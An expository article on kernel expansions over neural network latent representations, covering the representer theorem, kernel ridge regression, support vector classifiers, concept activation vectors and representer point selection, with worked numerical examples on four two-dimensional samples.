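# Linear, polynomial and radial basis kernels over neural representations, and how readable their explanations are

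## What a kernel expansion over a learned representation is

A kernel expansion is a function that scores a new input by comparing it with stored examples. It multiplies the input's similarity to each example by a fixed weight and adds up the products. The kernel is the formula for the similarity. Kernel expansions were widely used in machine learning from the mid-1990s, most notably in the support vector machine, a classifier that keeps only the training examples that determine the boundary between two classes. *A representer theorem for deep neural networks* (Unser, 2018) recounts how deep neural networks then overtook them in image classification and speech recognition. Kernel expansions are now also used to study neural networks. A researcher who cannot interpret a network directly fits an expansion to its internal activations and examines the size and sign of each stored example's weight.

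Any hidden layer divides a network into two parts, and Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, write the network as l(g(x)). The first part, g, turns the input x into a vector h = g(x), called the latent representation of x at that layer. The remaining layers, l, turn h into the output, such as a probability for each class. If x is a photograph and the layer has 512 units, h is a list of 512 numbers.

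The simplest function to put on top of h is a weighted sum of its coordinates. A basis-function expansion is more general. One chooses functions φ_1, …, φ_p in advance and fits only the weights in

f(h) = w_0 + Σ_j w_j φ_j(h).

The φ_j may be the coordinates of h, their squares and products, or bump-shaped functions that peak at chosen points. Fitting f is no harder than linear regression, because f is linear in the weights even when it is nonlinear in h. The course notes *Representations for machine learning* describe the version with bumps, called a radial basis function network. The designer must choose the number of centres p and their locations c_j, which can come from the data or a clustering algorithm. Each feature is then φ_j(h) = exp(−‖h − c_j‖²/2σ_j²).

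A kernel expansion settles the matter by putting one basis function on every training sample. Sample i contributes k(h_i, ·), the function that returns the similarity of any h to the stored h_i, and the sum becomes

f(h) = Σ_i α_i k(h_i, h),

sometimes with a constant added. Once the kernel is fixed, only the example weights α_i remain to fit. The number of terms now depends on the size of the training set and no longer on a designer's choice of p.

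### Kernels and feature maps

Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, call a similarity score k a kernel when there is a map Φ for which k(h, h') = ⟨Φ(h), Φ(h')⟩, an inner product in the space that Φ maps into. Φ is called the feature map and that space the feature space. For example, if h = (a, b) and h' = (a', b') are latent representations with two coordinates, the function (h·h')² expands to a²a'² + 2aba'b' + b²b'². This is the dot product of the three-dimensional feature vectors (a², √2·ab, b²) and (a'², √2·a'b', b'²). With hundreds of coordinates and a higher degree, computing the feature vectors becomes impractical, but the kernel still requires only one dot product raised to a power. Computing the kernel directly instead of constructing the feature vectors is called the "kernel trick".

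There is a test for whether a feature map exists, and it does not require finding one. A symmetric function k is positive definite if, for any finite set of points and any real numbers c_i,

Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j k(h_i, h_j) ≥ 0.

Every kernel passes this test, since the double sum is the squared length of the vector Σ c_i Φ(h_i). Conversely, if k passes, then sending h to the function k(·, h) is a valid feature map. The kernel matrix is the n by n table of values k(h_i, h_j) over the training samples, and a solver computes the weights from it. *Notes on Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (2025) restates the Moore–Aronszajn theorem, by which each positive definite kernel corresponds to exactly one space of functions, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Choosing a kernel therefore means choosing a family of functions and a norm ‖f‖, a measure of size that a fitting procedure can penalise.

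Three kernels account for most of the work on latent representations.

| Kernel | Formula | Parameters | Feature space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | h·h' | none | the coordinates of h |
| Polynomial | (c + h·h')^p | degree p, offset c ≥ 0 | products of up to p coordinates (exactly p if c = 0) |
| Radial basis | exp(−γ‖h − h'‖²) | rate γ > 0 | infinite-dimensional |

The linear and polynomial kernels depend on the dot product, so long vectors score high. The radial basis kernel, also called Gaussian, depends only on distance. It equals 1 when two representations coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernels differ less when every vector has length one, because distance then depends only on the dot product: ‖h − h'‖² = 2 − 2h·h'. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) uses this identity to show that on normalised embeddings the Gaussian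 kernel is equivalent to the exponential of the dot product, the similarity used in transformer attention. It still differs from the linear kernel, because a sum of exponentials is nonlinear. Because normalisation affects how much the kernels differ, a comparison of them is hard to interpret unless the experimenters say whether they normalised the representations.

### Why the solution is a sum over training samples

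Centring the basis functions on the training samples does not exclude any function that minimises a loss on those samples plus a penalty that grows with ‖f‖. By the representer theorem, every such minimiser over the kernel's entire function space has the form Σ α_i k(h_i, h). Finding one therefore requires finding only the n coefficients α_i, even if the space is infinite-dimensional.

Any candidate f is the sum of a linear combination of the functions k(h_i, ·) and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. In this space, the value of f at h_i is the inner product of f with k(h_i, ·), so the remainder doesn't affect the value at any training sample or the loss. But a nonzero remainder increases ‖f‖ and therefore the penalty, so the remainder of any minimiser is zero.

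Hofmann and colleagues state the theorem for any loss that depends on f only through its values at the training samples, and for any penalty that strictly increases with the norm. Unser adds that there is exactly one solution if the loss is also convex. The theorem does not cover penalties on the sizes of individual coefficients, such as the lasso's. It also does not guarantee that the sum will be short. Some losses, such as the support vector machine's, make many α_i zero, while others leave all n terms in place.

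Gradient descent leads to the same form without a penalty term. Write f(h) = w·Φ(h) and start from w = 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is a sum over training samples, Σ_i (∂loss/∂f(h_i)) Φ(h_i), so each step adds a combination of the training features to w, and w stays in their span. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (Barzilai, Margalit and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a second route to the expansion, alongside the representer theorem. Here α_i is the coefficient on Φ(h_i) accumulated over all the steps. If w starts elsewhere, plain gradient descent can leave part of the initial weights in f as a term that no training sample accounts for.

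### Two readings of one function

Since w = Σ α_i Φ(h_i), the same f can be described by its coefficients on features, w, or by its weights on examples, α_i. *Large-scale Kernel Methods and Applications to Lifelong Robot Learning* (2019) writes the linear case as w·x = Σ α_i x_i·x and obtains the other kernels by replacing the dot product with k.

Suppose two training samples have representations (1, 2) and (2, 0), with weights 1 and −0.5. For a new h = (3, 1), the similarities are 5 and 6, and the score is 5 − 3 = 2. Adding up the weighted samples first gives w = (0, 2), and w·h is again 2. A reader can see from the coefficients in w that the first coordinate has no effect on the score, but only the list of weighted samples shows that h resembles both samples and that the second one lowers the score, and that list doesn't directly show that the first coordinate cancels out. *A simple mean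 field model of feature learning* (2025) gives a general version, in which a change of basis turns coefficients on basis functions into weights on training samples and leaves the predictions unchanged.

Whether a person can use both readings depends on the kernel. With a linear kernel, w has one entry per latent coordinate. A degree-two polynomial kernel over a 768-dimensional representation has about 296,000 distinct products to weigh, too many for anyone to read, though each could be named. A radial basis kernel has infinitely many features, so a person can read only the weights on examples. Groenen and Greenacre (2025), in *Interpretable Kernels*, regard this loss of interpretation in terms of the original features as a major drawback of kernels as currently used, but they show that the coefficients can be recovered under some conditions.

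A coefficient on unit 212 of a hidden layer has no obvious meaning, unlike a regression coefficient on income. The weight vector w is therefore a direction in latent space that still needs interpreting, whereas the stored examples are photographs or sentences that a person can look at. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) explains predictions through such examples. It writes a network's score for a class as a sum of terms α_i h_i·h over the training set, using the last hidden layer. A term is large only if the weight and the similarity are both large, and its sign shows whether the example raises or lowers the score. In one case, the network mistook an antelope for a deer. The training images that most strongly suppressed the correct answer showed antelopes beside other, bigger animals and were labelled as the other animal. This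 points to a labelling problem in the data, which a weight vector over hidden units would hardly have shown.

### What the expansion is fitted to

The formula for f is the same whatever it predicts, but the meaning of a good fit depends on the target. The target can be a concept that a person defines by example. To study stripes, a user collects pictures with and without them, and Crabbé and van der Schaar fit a kernel classifier that separates the two sets in latent space. They then use it to describe the network's classes, for instance by counting how many zebra images the classifier labels as striped. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) applies the idea to language models. Its method labels each prompt 1 or 0 for whether it belongs to a concept, trains a linear predictor or a kernel machine on each layer's activations, and combines the layers into a single detector.

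A probe is a small model that predicts some property of the input from h. It works the same way as a concept classifier, but its purpose is to test whether the layer carries information about that property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a network that classifies the sentiment of a text and a probe that predicts parts of speech from the network's intermediate activations. He stresses that a successful probe shows a correlation between the representation and the property, but doesn't show whether the network uses the property. The same caution applies to concept classifiers, which are probes used for explanation.

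A surrogate is a simpler function fitted to the network's own output, so that a person can read it in place of the network. Yeh and colleagues make one from a trained network by refitting its last layer, with a penalty on the weights, to match the network's outputs instead of the true labels. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) instead fit a kernel model to the same labelled data that the network learned from. Their fitting objective does not include agreement with the network, so they measure it afterwards.

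These targets also differ in what an error means. If a surrogate disagrees with the network, the surrogate is wrong. A concept classifier's errors may come from poor labels, a kernel that is too rigid, or a layer that does not encode the concept, and the error rate alone does not distinguish these causes.

### Latent representations and raw inputs

All three kernels also work directly on raw inputs. Barzilai and colleagues applied polynomial and radial basis kernels to image pixels. They reconstructed faces from only the outputs of a radial basis model trained on 500 celebrity photographs, which shows how literally an expansion carries its training data.

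A kernel over pixels, though, measures the similarity of pixel values. Hofmann and colleagues point out that a polynomial or Gaussian kernel gives identical results if one shuffles the pixels of every image in the same way, so it ignores which pixels are neighbours. Applying the kernel to g(x) lets it use whatever the network has learned about such structure. Shuffling the coordinates of h in the same way for every input also leaves the kernel unchanged, but the order of units in a fully connected layer carries no information.

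A kernel expansion over a learned representation is formally almost the same as one over the inputs, because k(g(x), g(x')) is itself a kernel on inputs, with feature map Φ(g(x)). But g must stay frozen, since further training would put the stored h_i out of date. The neural tangent kernel, which compares inputs through the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters, draws on every layer instead of one. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* counts it as an advantage that a one-parameter kernel leaves the complexity in the embedding and keeps the comparison itself open to inspection. This also limits the explanation, because an expansion can show that a picture scored high because it lies near forty zebra photographs in latent space, but not why g placed it there.

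### When an expansion is interpretable

A kernel expansion, which is a sum of similarities, is interpretable only if it is short enough to inspect, faithful to the network, and stable when refitted. It can fail any one of these requirements while meeting the other two.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) offers a strict standard, under which a person should be able to hold the whole model in mind and work through its calculations in a reasonable time, though "reasonable" is subjective. An expansion with 50,000 terms is too long to meet this standard, however simple its kernel. Showing only the ten largest terms for a given prediction helps if they make up most of the score. Otherwise, the reader sees a different function from the one that made the prediction.

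Faithfulness is how closely a surrogate or explanation matches what the network computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. The two are especially easy to confuse in explanations by example, because three zebra photographs beside the answer "zebra" will persuade almost anyone, whether or not the network relied on them. For a surrogate, one can at least measure agreement with the network's outputs. Engel and colleagues argue that test accuracy is a poor measure of this agreement. A network and a surrogate that are each right 90% of the time can still disagree on a fifth of all inputs. Engel and colleagues instead compare how the two rank inputs by predicted probability. Even if the outputs agree perfectly, concluding that the reasoning also matches requires assuming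 that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this assumption but don't settle whether it is valid. They also want faithfulness judged by degree, since any approximation will deviate somewhere.

An explanation is stable if it changes little when the training samples change. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) recommends checking that a sparse set of parameters is stable before interpreting it. A linear concept classifier is fit using a random sample of comparison examples, so the resulting vector varies with the sample. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) found that this variance falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of comparison examples, so halving the typical deviation takes about four times as many. The weights on training examples can be less stable than the function they define.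 If the training set contains two nearly identical photographs and one is removed, the other can take over most of its weight, which changes the ranking of the most important examples but barely changes the predictions.

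## How the kernel matrix is built from training samples

To fit a kernel expansion, a researcher chooses training samples and a layer, reduces each sample's activations to one vector, centres and scales the vectors, computes the kernel matrix K, and solves for the example weights.

An example with four samples is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a layer has only two units, so that each latent representation is a pair h = (a, b). Samples A = (1, 1) and B = (−1, −1) have the label +1, and C = (1, −1) and D = (−1, 1) have the label −1. The label is +1 when the two units have the same sign, and no straight line separates the two classes.

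### Samples, layer and pooling

For each concept classifier, Crabbé and van der Schaar draw 200 samples that show the concept and 200 that do not, all from the network's training set. On handwritten digits, accuracy stopped improving beyond about 200 samples of each kind. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) uses 60 concept images and 60 random ones. For language models, *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) reports that as few as 64 labelled prompts can be enough.

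The samples without the concept matter as much as those with it, because the classifier will use any difference between the two sets. Random photographs, for example, differ from photographs of zebras in much more than stripes. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) narrows the difference by putting each prompt into two templates, one with information about the task and one without. A classifier trained on these pairs can't rely on the prompt's subject, but it can still rely on incidental wording in the templates.

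The choice of layer also affects how to interpret a classifier's failure. In a network that identifies bird species, some of Crabbé and van der Schaar's classifiers at two intermediate layers did no better than chance by a permutation test, while the average accuracy at the penultimate layer was 93%. A researcher who tried only an intermediate layer might have concluded that the network had not learned those concepts. Beaglehole and colleagues avoid having to choose a layer by combining predictors from every layer.

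A transformer produces one vector per token and a convolutional network one per image position, but computing K requires one vector per sample. Beaglehole and colleagues use the vector at the last token, which is the only one that can depend on the whole prompt in a model that processes tokens from left to right. For images, one option is to join the vectors from every position. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, this gives 100,352 numbers per image (2,048 channels at each of 49 positions). The same object can then produce dissimilar vectors if it appears in different corners of the image.

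Averaging over positions removes that problem but can also remove the signal. Suppose one image has the activations of A at one position and B at another, both labelled +1, and a second image has those of C and D, both labelled −1. Both images average to (0, 0), so no kernel can separate them after averaging.

### Centring and scaling

Centring subtracts the training samples' mean from every latent representation. This changes dot products but not distances, so the radial basis kernel stays the same. If the layer added 100 to both coordinates of the four samples, all their dot products would lie between 19,602 and 20,402, and the linear kernel would mostly measure the shared offset. Schmalwasser and colleagues subtract the mean of the concept and random images combined. The same stored mean must be subtracted from a new input's representation before it is scored.

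Groenen and Greenacre centre K itself to add a constant to f without penalising it. They subtract the row and column means from K and add back the overall mean, which has the same effect as centring the feature vectors Φ(h_i). With the linear kernel, this is the same as centring h. In the four-sample example, the latents and the labels both average to zero, so neither kind of centring changes the fitted function.

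Scaling usually means dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. All three kernels add up contributions from the coordinates, as products in the linear and polynomial kernels and as squared differences in the radial basis kernel, so multiplying one coordinate by 10 in every sample multiplies its contribution by 100. A unit with large activations can therefore dominate the similarity even if it has nothing to do with the concept. Scaling prevents this, but it also magnifies units that barely vary, including any whose variation is only noise.

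Beaglehole and colleagues learn the scaling from the labels. They fit a kernel predictor, measure how steeply it changes along each direction in latent space, stretch distances along the steep directions, and refit. They use the Laplace kernel, which is related to the radial basis kernel but decays exponentially with distance instead of squared distance.

### The three kernel matrices

Each cell below contains one row of a kernel matrix, with the columns in the order A, B, C, D. The polynomial kernel has degree 2 and offset 1, and the radial basis kernel has γ = 1/4.

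| Sample | Label | Linear, h·h' | Polynomial, (1 + h·h')² | Radial basis, exp(−‖h − h'‖²/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1) | +1 | 2, −2, 0, 0 | 9, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.135, 0.368, 0.368 |
| B (−1, −1) | +1 | −2, 2, 0, 0 | 1, 9, 1, 1 | 0.135, 1, 0.368, 0.368 |
| C (1, −1) | −1 | 0, 0, 2, −2 | 1, 1, 9, 1 | 0.368, 0.368, 1, 0.135 |
| D (−1, 1) | −1 | 0, 0, −2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 9 | 0.368, 0.368, 0.135, 1 |

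A is no more similar to B, which shares its label, than to C or D under any of the three kernels. Under the radial basis kernel, C and D are each nearly three times as similar to A as B is. Labelling each sample by its most similar neighbour would therefore fail, but the polynomial and radial basis kernels can both fit the labels exactly with suitable sample weights.

### Kernel ridge regression

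The simplest weights don't need to be fitted. Crabbé and van der Schaar define a "concept density" as the average similarity to the samples with the concept minus the average similarity to those without it, so every weight is 1/N or −1/N for sets of size N. With a linear kernel and two sets of equal size, this gives the same direction that Schmalwasser and colleagues compute, which runs from the overall mean towards the mean of the concept images. Equal weights ignore redundancy, so ten copies of one photograph count ten times.

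Kernel ridge regression chooses the weights by minimising

Σ_i (y_i − f(h_i))² + λ‖f‖²,

where y_i is the label of sample i and λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. By the representer theorem, the solution is a kernel expansion. Its values at the training samples are Kα and its squared norm is αᵀKα. Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero gives K(Kα + λα − y) = 0, which holds when

α = (K + λI)⁻¹y.

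*K-Inverse-RFM* (Pasternak, 2025) gives this closed form for a general kernel. If the squared errors are averaged instead of summed, nλ replaces λ, so values of λ from different papers may not be comparable. Beaglehole and colleagues give the formula with λ = 0, which fits every training label exactly if K is invertible. Since K has n² entries, large training sets require approximations that keep only a subset of samples, called landmarks, as centres.

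The four labels contain no noise, so λ = 0 is a reasonable choice for the example. With the linear kernel, Ky = 0, so K has no inverse. No weights can fit the labels, because a linear function without a constant always gives A and B opposite scores. Adding a constant does not help. A small positive λ makes the formula solvable and gives α = y/λ, so at λ = 0.1 every sample has a weight of 10 or −10. However, the weighted samples cancel, and f is zero everywhere.

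The polynomial matrix is 8I plus a matrix of ones. The labels sum to zero, so the matrix of ones has no effect on them. Hence Ky = 8y and α = y/8, and the expansion is

f(h) = [(1 + a + b)² + (1 − a − b)² − (1 + a − b)² − (1 − a + b)²]/8 = ab.

The four squares reduce to the product of the two coordinates, which is the rule that generated the labels.

Multiplying the first row of the radial basis matrix by the label vector gives 1 + 0.135 − 0.368 − 0.368 ≈ 0.400. Each of the other rows gives 0.400 times its own label, so α ≈ y/0.400 ≈ 2.50y. These weights are 20 times the polynomial ones, but the two kernels produce values on different scales, so the ratio doesn't measure how important the samples are.

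When λ is positive, the weights also have a direct meaning. Rearranging the formula gives

α_i = (y_i − f(h_i))/λ,

so each weight is the sample's remaining error divided by λ. The samples with the largest weights are those the function fits worst. They may be unusual or mislabelled, and a reader who takes them for the most typical examples of a concept will misread the list.

### The support vector classifier

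Kernel ridge regression penalises a score of 9 for a sample labelled +1, because 9 is far from 1. A classifier only needs the score to fall on the correct side of the boundary by some margin. The support vector classifier requires y_i f(h_i) ≥ 1 where possible and otherwise keeps ‖f‖ small. It writes the weights as α_i = y_i s_i, with s_i ≥ 0, and maximises

Σ_i s_i − ½ Σ_i Σ_j s_i s_j y_i y_j k(h_i, h_j)

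subject to Σ_i s_i y_i = 0. The usual version also caps each s_i at a constant C, so that it can tolerate some errors. A smaller C allows more of them. The classifier then adds a constant to the weighted sum and takes the sign of the result.

Any sample beyond the margin, with y_i f(h_i) > 1, gets a weight of exactly zero. The samples with nonzero weights are the support vectors. All four samples in the example lie exactly on the margin, so the classifier gives them the same weights as kernel ridge regression, provided that C is at least as large as the weights' magnitude. These weights are y/8 for the polynomial kernel and about 2.50y for the radial basis kernel.

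Adding a fifth sample, E = (3, 3) with the label +1, shows how the two methods differ. The polynomial function ab already gives E a score of 9, so the support vector classifier assigns E a weight of zero and does not change the other weights. Kernel ridge regression with λ = 0 must bring the score down to exactly 1. The weights on A to E become 1.125, 0.5625, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.1875, so E has a negative weight despite its positive label. In a support vector classifier, the sign of a nonzero weight always matches the label, which makes its list of examples easier to read.

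Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that when the activations have many more dimensions than there are samples, most samples are likely to become support vectors. They found high proportions of support vectors in modern image networks with a linear kernel. Concept classifiers usually have this imbalance, with perhaps 120 images and 100,000 activations per image. A person may therefore have to inspect more examples than the method's reputation for sparse solutions suggests.

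### Scoring a new input

To score a new input, one passes it through the network up to the chosen layer, applies the same pooling, centring and scaling, and computes its kernel value with each stored sample that has a nonzero weight. The score is the weighted sum of these values. The cut-off depends on the label coding. It is zero for labels of +1 and −1, while *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* uses 0.5, the midpoint of its 0 and 1 labels.

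The polynomial and radial basis functions agree on all four training samples, but not elsewhere.

| New input | Kernel | Kernel values with A, B, C, D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | Polynomial | 4, 0, 1, 1 | 0.25 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | Radial basis | 0.882, 0.325, 0.535, 0.535 | about 0.34 |
| (10, 10) | Polynomial | 441, 361, 1, 1 | 100 |
| (10, 10) | Radial basis | all below 10⁻¹⁷ | about 0 |

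At (0.5, 0.5), the two functions give similar scores. At (10, 10), the polynomial score is 100 times the score of any positive training sample, although the nearest sample is more than 12 units away. The radial basis score there is positive but almost zero, because no training sample is nearby. If a classifier reported only the sign, it would label the input +1, and the user wouldn't see how little evidence supports that label. Both functions fit the training samples perfectly, so we can't use those samples to tell which is better at (10, 10).

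### Setting γ and λ

The rate γ determines how far apart two representations can be and still count as similar. A common starting point is the median heuristic, which sets γ from the typical distance between samples. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (2017) takes H, the median squared distance over all pairs, and sets the bandwidth ν to √(H/2). For the kernel exp(−‖h − h'‖²/2ν²), this gives γ = 1/H. Some authors use ν = √H, which halves γ. In the example, four of the six pairs have a squared distance of 4 and two have 8, so H = 4 and γ = 1/4, the value used above.

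A suitable γ depends heavily on layer size. If two samples are drawn independently from the same distribution, with variance σ² in each of d coordinates, their expected squared distance is 2σ²d, which follows from a formula in *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014). For 768 standardised units, this is 1,536. At γ = 1/4, a typical kernel value would be about e⁻³⁸⁴, and K would be practically the identity matrix. The function would then reproduce the training labels and return zero almost everywhere else. Crabbé and van der Schaar write the kernel with γ inside the square, so their γ² corresponds to γ here.

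The median heuristic does not correct for badly scaled coordinates. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) shows that the squared bandwidth, with ν = √H, is about twice the sum of the coordinates' variances, so it depends mainly on the coordinates with the largest variances. Multiplying the first coordinate of the four samples by 10 raises the linear kernel between A and C from 0 to 99 and the polynomial kernel from 1 to 10,000. If γ stays at 1/4, the radial basis kernel between A and D falls from 0.368 to e⁻¹⁰⁰, and the score of the input at (0.5, 0.5), which moves to (5, 0.5), falls from 0.34 to about 0.001.

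Recomputing the median gives γ = 1/400, but A and C, which have opposite labels, now have a similarity of 0.990. The second coordinate barely affects the kernel, so the weights have to grow from 2.50 to about 159 to separate A from C. At λ = 0, the polynomial kernel still recovers the product of the original coordinates, so rescaling a coordinate can change K greatly without changing the fitted function.

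The penalty λ limits the size of the weights. If the labels change by a vector of length δ, the weights change by at most δ/(e + λ), where e is the smallest eigenvalue of K. A larger λ makes the weights more stable but moves the training scores further from their labels. In the example, y is an eigenvector of the radial basis matrix with the smallest eigenvalue, so the trade-off is easy to compute for several values of γ using the original unscaled samples.

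| γ | Size of each weight, λ = 0 | Score at (0.5, 0.5), λ = 0 | Size of training scores, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 650 | 0.254 | 0.015 |
| 0.25 | 2.50 | 0.342 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.000004 | 0.91 |

At γ = 0.01, the four samples are almost identical under the kernel, and the fit relies on small differences between large terms. Setting λ to 0.1 reduces the largest possible effect of a label change on the weights from a factor of 650 to about 10, but it also shrinks the training scores almost to zero. At γ = 0.25, the same λ reduces each score by only a fifth, so γ and λ have to be chosen together. The right λ also depends on the kernel. At λ = 1, the training scores are 0.89 with the polynomial kernel and 0.29 with the radial basis kernel at γ = 0.25. Comparing kernels at one fixed λ can therefore put one of them at a disadvantage merely because of the scale of its values.

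Training accuracy cannot guide any of these choices. With λ = 0, the radial basis kernel fits distinct samples perfectly at every γ, including γ = 25, where the function is nearly zero halfway between a training sample and the origin. Researchers usually fit on one set of samples, choose the settings on a validation set, and report accuracy on a separate test set. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* projects last-token activations onto a single direction and fits ridge regressions with six values of λ from 0.0001 to 10. It selects the regression with the highest validation accuracy and evaluates only that one on the test set.

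When Crabbé and van der Schaar compared kernels on digit concepts, the Matérn kernel, which is also a function of distance, classified the training samples perfectly but did worse than the radial basis kernel on validation samples. For the bird concepts, they also ran an automated search over the kernel type, its width and the error penalty. The tuned classifiers averaged 93%, the same as classifiers with the software's default settings. This suggests that careful tuning is not always necessary, but the result comes from only one dataset and one layer, which is weak evidence for skipping it.

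A more flexible kernel can also do much worse on new samples. In *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026) corrupted the prompts given to GPT-2, a small language model, restored individual activations, and summarised the effects on the model's output as graphs. They trained support vector classifiers to tell which of two kinds of corruption a graph came from. On one set of graph features, the linear kernel reached an accuracy of 0.912 and the radial basis kernel only 0.615 (guessing would give 0.5). These inputs were summaries of interventions, not latent representations, and the gap could be due to a poorly chosen γ as easily as to an unsuitable kernel.

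Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri avoided a common source of leakage by building their test graphs from prompts not used in the training graphs. Each graph combined a random 75% of the available prompts, so two graphs from the same pool shared many of them, and splitting the finished graphs at random would have put the same prompts in both the training and test sets. Similarly, all versions of an original, such as one prompt in two templates or several crops of one photograph, should go into the same set. Otherwise the radial basis kernel in particular can score well by matching near-copies of its stored samples, and validation will favour a γ that is too large.

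## The linear kernel and its two readings

A linear-kernel expansion reduces to a single weight vector w:

f(h) = Σ_i α_i (h_i·h) = (Σ_i α_i h_i)·h = w·h.

For 50,000 images and a layer of 512 units, the 512 numbers in w replace the 25.6 million in the stored samples. The score rises fastest in the direction of w and doesn't change at right angles to it, so a person can try to match that direction with a concept. But very different directions can separate the same images equally well, and different weightings of the stored samples can add up to exactly the same w.

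### Concept activation vectors

A linear probe has this form, usually with a constant added. Schmalwasser and colleagues trace fitting linear classifiers to intermediate layers back to Alain (2016). *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) used such classifiers to explain networks through concepts. The user trains a linear classifier, usually a support vector machine, to separate images of a concept from random images. The concept activation vector is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, v = w/‖w‖. The user can choose a concept that nobody considered while training the network. If the classifier performs poorly, people usually conclude that the layer has not learned the concept, although a curved boundary might still separate the two sets.

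Since accuracy alone cannot show that the network uses the concept, the method also brings in the remaining layers. If l_k(h) is the score they give to class k, the sensitivity of that score to the concept is the directional derivative

S_k(x) = ∇l_k(h)·v, with h = g(x).

The sensitivity is positive if a small step from h in the direction v raises the class score. The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of the class's images with positive sensitivity. Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated one of the original experiments on GoogleNet, an image classifier, using the class "ladybug". The concepts "polka-dotted" and "striped" scored higher than "zigzagged", especially in later layers. The researchers suspect that the stripes are blades of grass, which appear in many ladybug photographs.

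The TCAV score uses only the sign of each sensitivity, so a value of 0.001 counts as much as 10. In the last hidden layer, l_k is linear, so its gradient is the same for every image and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. In earlier layers, the sign can differ between images. For example, if l_k(a, b) = ab and v = (1, 0), the sensitivity is b, which is positive at (1, 1) and negative at (1, −1).

Sensitivity also measures the effect of a step in latent space that may not correspond to any change in a real image. It shows how the later layers respond to v, but treating this as sensitivity to stripes requires assuming that v represents only stripes.

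### How well the images determine the direction

When the representation has far more dimensions than there are training images, many directions separate those images. Schmalwasser and colleagues refitted each concept's classifier with 30 different sets of random images. In the last block of ResNet50, linear support vector machines averaged 98% accuracy on held-out images, but two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.19, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

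FastCAV, their difference-of-means method, also reached 98% accuracy, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82. Some of this gap comes from the set-up, since the concept images stayed the same in every run and the support vector solver added its own randomness. Still, a user who trained one support vector machine and checked only its accuracy would not have known that another set of random images could give a very different vector. In most cases, TCAV scores based on support vector machines also varied more between runs than those based on FastCAV.

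A direction can be stable without being the best detector. Suppose one unit responds to a concept plus the brightness of the background, a = c + z, and another responds to brightness alone, b = z. If brightness varies in the same way in both sets of images, their means differ only in a, and FastCAV finds the direction (1, 0). The resulting score, c + z, still includes brightness. A trained classifier can find (1, −1), which removes it, since a − b = c. But a step along (1, −1) also changes b, which doesn't depend on the concept, so this vector detects the concept better than (1, 0) does but is a worse description of how the concept appears in the layer.

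The two directions coincide if the samples in each set follow Gaussian distributions that vary equally in every direction. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that, under those assumptions, FastCAV is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating two groups. Real activations are unlikely to meet the assumptions exactly, but the effect on accuracy was small. Averaged over the layers of ResNet50, FastCAV reached 89% accuracy and support vector machines reached 87%. In a smaller comparison, ridge classification, which amounts to kernel ridge regression with a linear kernel, reached 93%.

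FastCAV was on average 46 times faster than the support vector machines. This made it practical to track concepts as a ResNet50 trained, using 100 sets of random images after every pass through the training data. Schmalwasser and colleagues ranked texture concepts by how accurately the vectors detected them during training. "Wave" ranked first in the earliest block of layers and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout.

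### Representer point selection

To explain a network through examples, Yeh and colleagues start from its last layer, where the class scores are already linear in h. Let w_j be the last layer's weight vector for class j, f_j(h) = w_j·h the score of that class before the network converts scores to probabilities, and L_i the loss on training sample i. Suppose that training minimises

(1/n) Σ_i L_i + λ Σ_j ‖w_j‖².

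At a minimum, or at any other stationary point, the derivative with respect to w_j is zero:

(1/n) Σ_i (∂L_i/∂f_j(h_i)) h_i + 2λw_j = 0.

Solving for w_j gives

w_j = Σ_i α_ij h_i, with α_ij = −(1/(2λn)) ∂L_i/∂f_j(h_i).

The score of class j is therefore Σ_i α_ij h_i·h, a linear-kernel expansion with a separate set of weights for each class. The derivation needs a positive λ, because w_j otherwise drops out of the equation. It also needs an accurate stationary point, though not a global minimum or a penalty on the earlier layers. If training stops while the gradient is still r, the weighted sum differs from w_j by r/(2λ), which is 500r at λ = 0.001. Yeh and colleagues therefore finish training the last layer with a more precise optimiser.

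For the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative is the predicted probability minus the label, so

α_ij = (y_ij − p_ij)/(2λn),

where y_ij is 1 if sample i belongs to class j and 0 otherwise. Samples of class j get positive weights and all others get negative ones. As in kernel ridge regression, the largest weights go to the samples with the largest errors.

When Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer to match a trained network, the network's probabilities replace y_ij. Each weight is then proportional to the network's probability minus the surrogate's on that sample. The penalty tends to make the surrogate less confident, so images that the network confidently assigns to class j usually have positive weights, but the label no longer determines the sign.

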